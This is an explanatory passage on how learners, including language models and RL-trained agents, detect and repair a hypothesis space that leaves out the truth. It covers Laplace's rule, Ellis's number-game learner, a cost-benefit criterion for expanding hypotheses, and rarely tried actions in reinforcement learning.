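A check of this kind reveals only the failures that someone thought to test for, and statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough. With enough data, though, a check will reject practically any model in social science, so Gelman and Shalizi advise testing for errors that would undermine the conclusions one cares about. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing" (2019)* notes that Gelman himself considers this philosophy underdeveloped.

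A learner can also detect that it left out the true hypothesis by running a flexible predictor alongside its own hypotheses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, use a predictor that assumes no family of rules and only counts the outcomes seen in each situation. They divide the probability it gave to the data by the probability given by the best-fitting hypothesis on the learner's list. If the list contains the true hypothesis, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. If every hypothesis on the list is false in a way the flexible predictor can detect, the ratio grows exponentially.

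Laplace's rule can serve this purpose for a coin. Suppose the learner with two permitted biases sees 60 heads in the first 100 tosses. Laplace's rule gives these data 27 times the probability that the better of the two biases does. After 120 heads in 200 tosses, the ratio is about 4,300. By then the learner is even more confident that the bias is 3/4, but the comparison shows that neither permitted bias is right.

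The flexible predictor gives "something else" a definite likelihood, which the catch-all lacked, but it is only a stand-in. Laplace's rule doesn't take order into account, so it would miss the alternating sequence, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can detect every pattern.

### Hypotheses that nobody generates

A learner can also leave out a hypothesis that has a positive prior. If the hypothesis space is every rule one can state in English, each rule may have a positive prior, but no learner can evaluate them all. In practice a learner evaluates the few that come to mind, and the others have no influence on its predictions.

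Sempere points out in *Memo on the grain of truth problem* that when forecasters try to list every possible outcome in advance, the list tends to become either messy or too abstract to use. Real events also fall on the boundaries between categories. For example, it is unclear whether a strike on a plastics factory counts as a strike on Iran's nuclear programme. Sempere thinks it works much better to watch events closely and form new hypotheses from them, although that also takes a lot of effort.

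*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Kevin Ellis, 2023) describes such a learner for the number game. A language model took the example numbers and proposed concepts in English, and a second step translated each proposal into a short program that listed the numbers it covered. The learner then weighted the proposals by prior times likelihood and ignored every other concept. It matched people's judgments closely with 50 to 100 proposals and a prior fitted to human answers, while Tenenbaum's model had used more than 5,000 hypotheses. The match was poor when the language model made its proposals without the examples, because there are too many number concepts to find the right one by guessing.

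An open-ended language also let this learner learn concepts that a fixed list had left out. Ellis taught 16 people two new concepts about coloured shapes, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". People picked up both within a few rounds, and the model learned the first in two rounds and the second in four. Another Bayesian model, which built its concepts from 28 logical building blocks, could not express either concept, so no amount of evidence would have enabled it to learn them.

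Recovery in such a system depends on the chance that the proposer comes up with the right concept. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 for each proposal, a hundred independent proposals will include the concept less than 10% of the time, even if its prior is high and it fits the data perfectly. Making new proposals as the data accumulate helps, as Ellis's model did in the experiments with shapes. But a proposer that has seen the data can also produce endless hypotheses tailored to them, like "97 and 16" for the number 16. Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem guards against such newcomers, while Ellis's learner relied on its prior to keep their probabilities low.

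The language models Ellis used are long out of date, and later work has turned to when to ask for more hypotheses. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model does so as each example arrives. Li and colleagues cite 2026 systems by Paramore and by Murphy that add hypotheses when a measure of fit crosses a fixed threshold, and one by Xiao and colleagues that adds them when it can't reach a goal under its current model.

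### When is a larger hypothesis space worth its price?

Li and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is the wrong criterion, because searching a richer set of hypotheses takes effort and the benefit depends on how many predictions remain. They test this in an artificial world of 16 positions in a row, each labelled 0 or 1. The learner's current hypotheses are threshold rules, which assign 1 to every position from some point upwards. The richer set adds intervals, where the labels return to 0 above an upper limit. Random errors flip 8% of the labels.

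When a prediction fails in this world, the failure has one of four sources:

- noise, which calls for no response;
- a lasting exception at a single position, which the learner can simply record;
- a change within the current family, where the threshold has moved;
- a rule from outside the family, an interval.

Only the last makes it worth paying for the richer set. Suppose there are H rounds left, and the learner thinks the richer set is needed with probability p. Doing without it loses Δ per round if it is needed, and having it loses δ per round if it isn't. Expanding now is better than never expanding if

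H × [p × Δ − (1 − p) × δ] > price.

Suppose a learner thinks there is a 0.7 probability (p) that its current hypotheses are all wrong. Adding new ones brings a one-time loss of 4 nats. After that, the learner gains 0.3 nats per round (Δ) if the current hypotheses are wrong and loses 0.05 nats per round (δ) if they aren't. It should therefore add hypotheses only if at least 21 rounds remain. With 10 rounds left, it should keep its current hypotheses, even though it believes they are probably wrong.

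In one of Li and colleagues' examples, 16 observations fit a threshold at position 4, except for two labels at position 15. An interval has a posterior of 0.71, and an exception at position 15 has 0.21. With a penalty of 4 nats for expanding and 30 rounds left, the best choice depends on which position comes up next. If it is position 2, where both explanations predict the same label, the learner should expand immediately. If it is position 16, where their predictions differ, the learner should wait for the label before deciding. If the penalty were much higher, it should just record the exception. The evidence is the same in all of these cases, so no rule based on evidence alone can choose correctly in all of them.

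Small neural networks trained in this world learned to make the choice well from their scores alone, without ever seeing the right action. They lost at most 0.09 nats per episode compared with a near-ideal policy. A trigger with a single evidence threshold lost 1.19 nats, and one with a threshold tuned separately for each price and horizon lost 0.42.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 checkpoints from three lines of existing language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They showed each model pairs of histories that each threshold rule fits equally well. Only one history in each pair had its odd labels where a single interval would account for them. An ideal Bayesian learner's predictions differ between the two histories by a known amount. With three odd positions, the language models' predictions differed by only 0.09 to 0.43 of that amount. The predictions of every Bayesian predictor with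 a prior of at least 0.005 on the richer family differed by more than 0.80 of it.

A small prior on intervals can't explain the models' weak response. A Bayesian learner with a small prior starts slowly and catches up as evidence accumulates, but none of the models' response curves had that shape for any prior. Their predictions shifted mostly as if the threshold had moved, which is how a learner without the richer family of hypotheses would explain the failures. But such a learner would treat the two histories in a pair identically, and the models distinguished them a little.

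The models' decisions were even worse than these predictions. Given only the history, the price and the number of rounds left, they chose the same action whatever the evidence. When the prompt stated how much expanding would gain per round, most took that number into account but ignored the price and the rounds left. Three models that could reason at length before answering weighed the gain, the price and the rounds left about correctly. Only one of these finished its reasoning when it had to work out the gain from the history alone, and it failed to do so. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

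Unlike conditionalisation, further training can change a prior directly. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues took small networks that had learned about intervals and trained them on data without any. The networks then behaved like Bayesian learners whose prior on intervals had fallen from 0.25 to about 1 in 25 million. When the original data returned, the prior recovered within 600 training steps.

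### Actions that are never tried

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successful attempts, an action the system never tries is like a hypothesis that nobody generates. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key fails twice, the other tool is more likely to work. The models first learned by imitating recorded games, and the researchers varied how often those games showed the player switching tools after two failures.

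The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and the learner can learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switches and wins. The researchers could estimate the number of groups with a winning switch before training, and a run with about 35 of them had an even chance of learning to switch. When the recorded games had shown the switch in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training on the 1-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

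Success in some puzzles could carry over to others. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, but it still learned to switch tools there because it had learned in general to change tools after failures.

A low starting probability slows a system that learns only from its own attempts far more than it slows a Bayesian learner, because the system has to wait until it happens to try the right hypothesis. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that an even chance of learning the 1-in-232 switch takes about four times their standard amount of training, and that a switch ten times rarer would take about 40 times the standard amount. The training needed grows in proportion to the rarity. For a Bayesian learner, a prior ten times smaller adds only 3.3 bits to the evidence it needs, because the learner works out how well every hypothesis on its list would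 have predicted the data, including those it thinks improbable.
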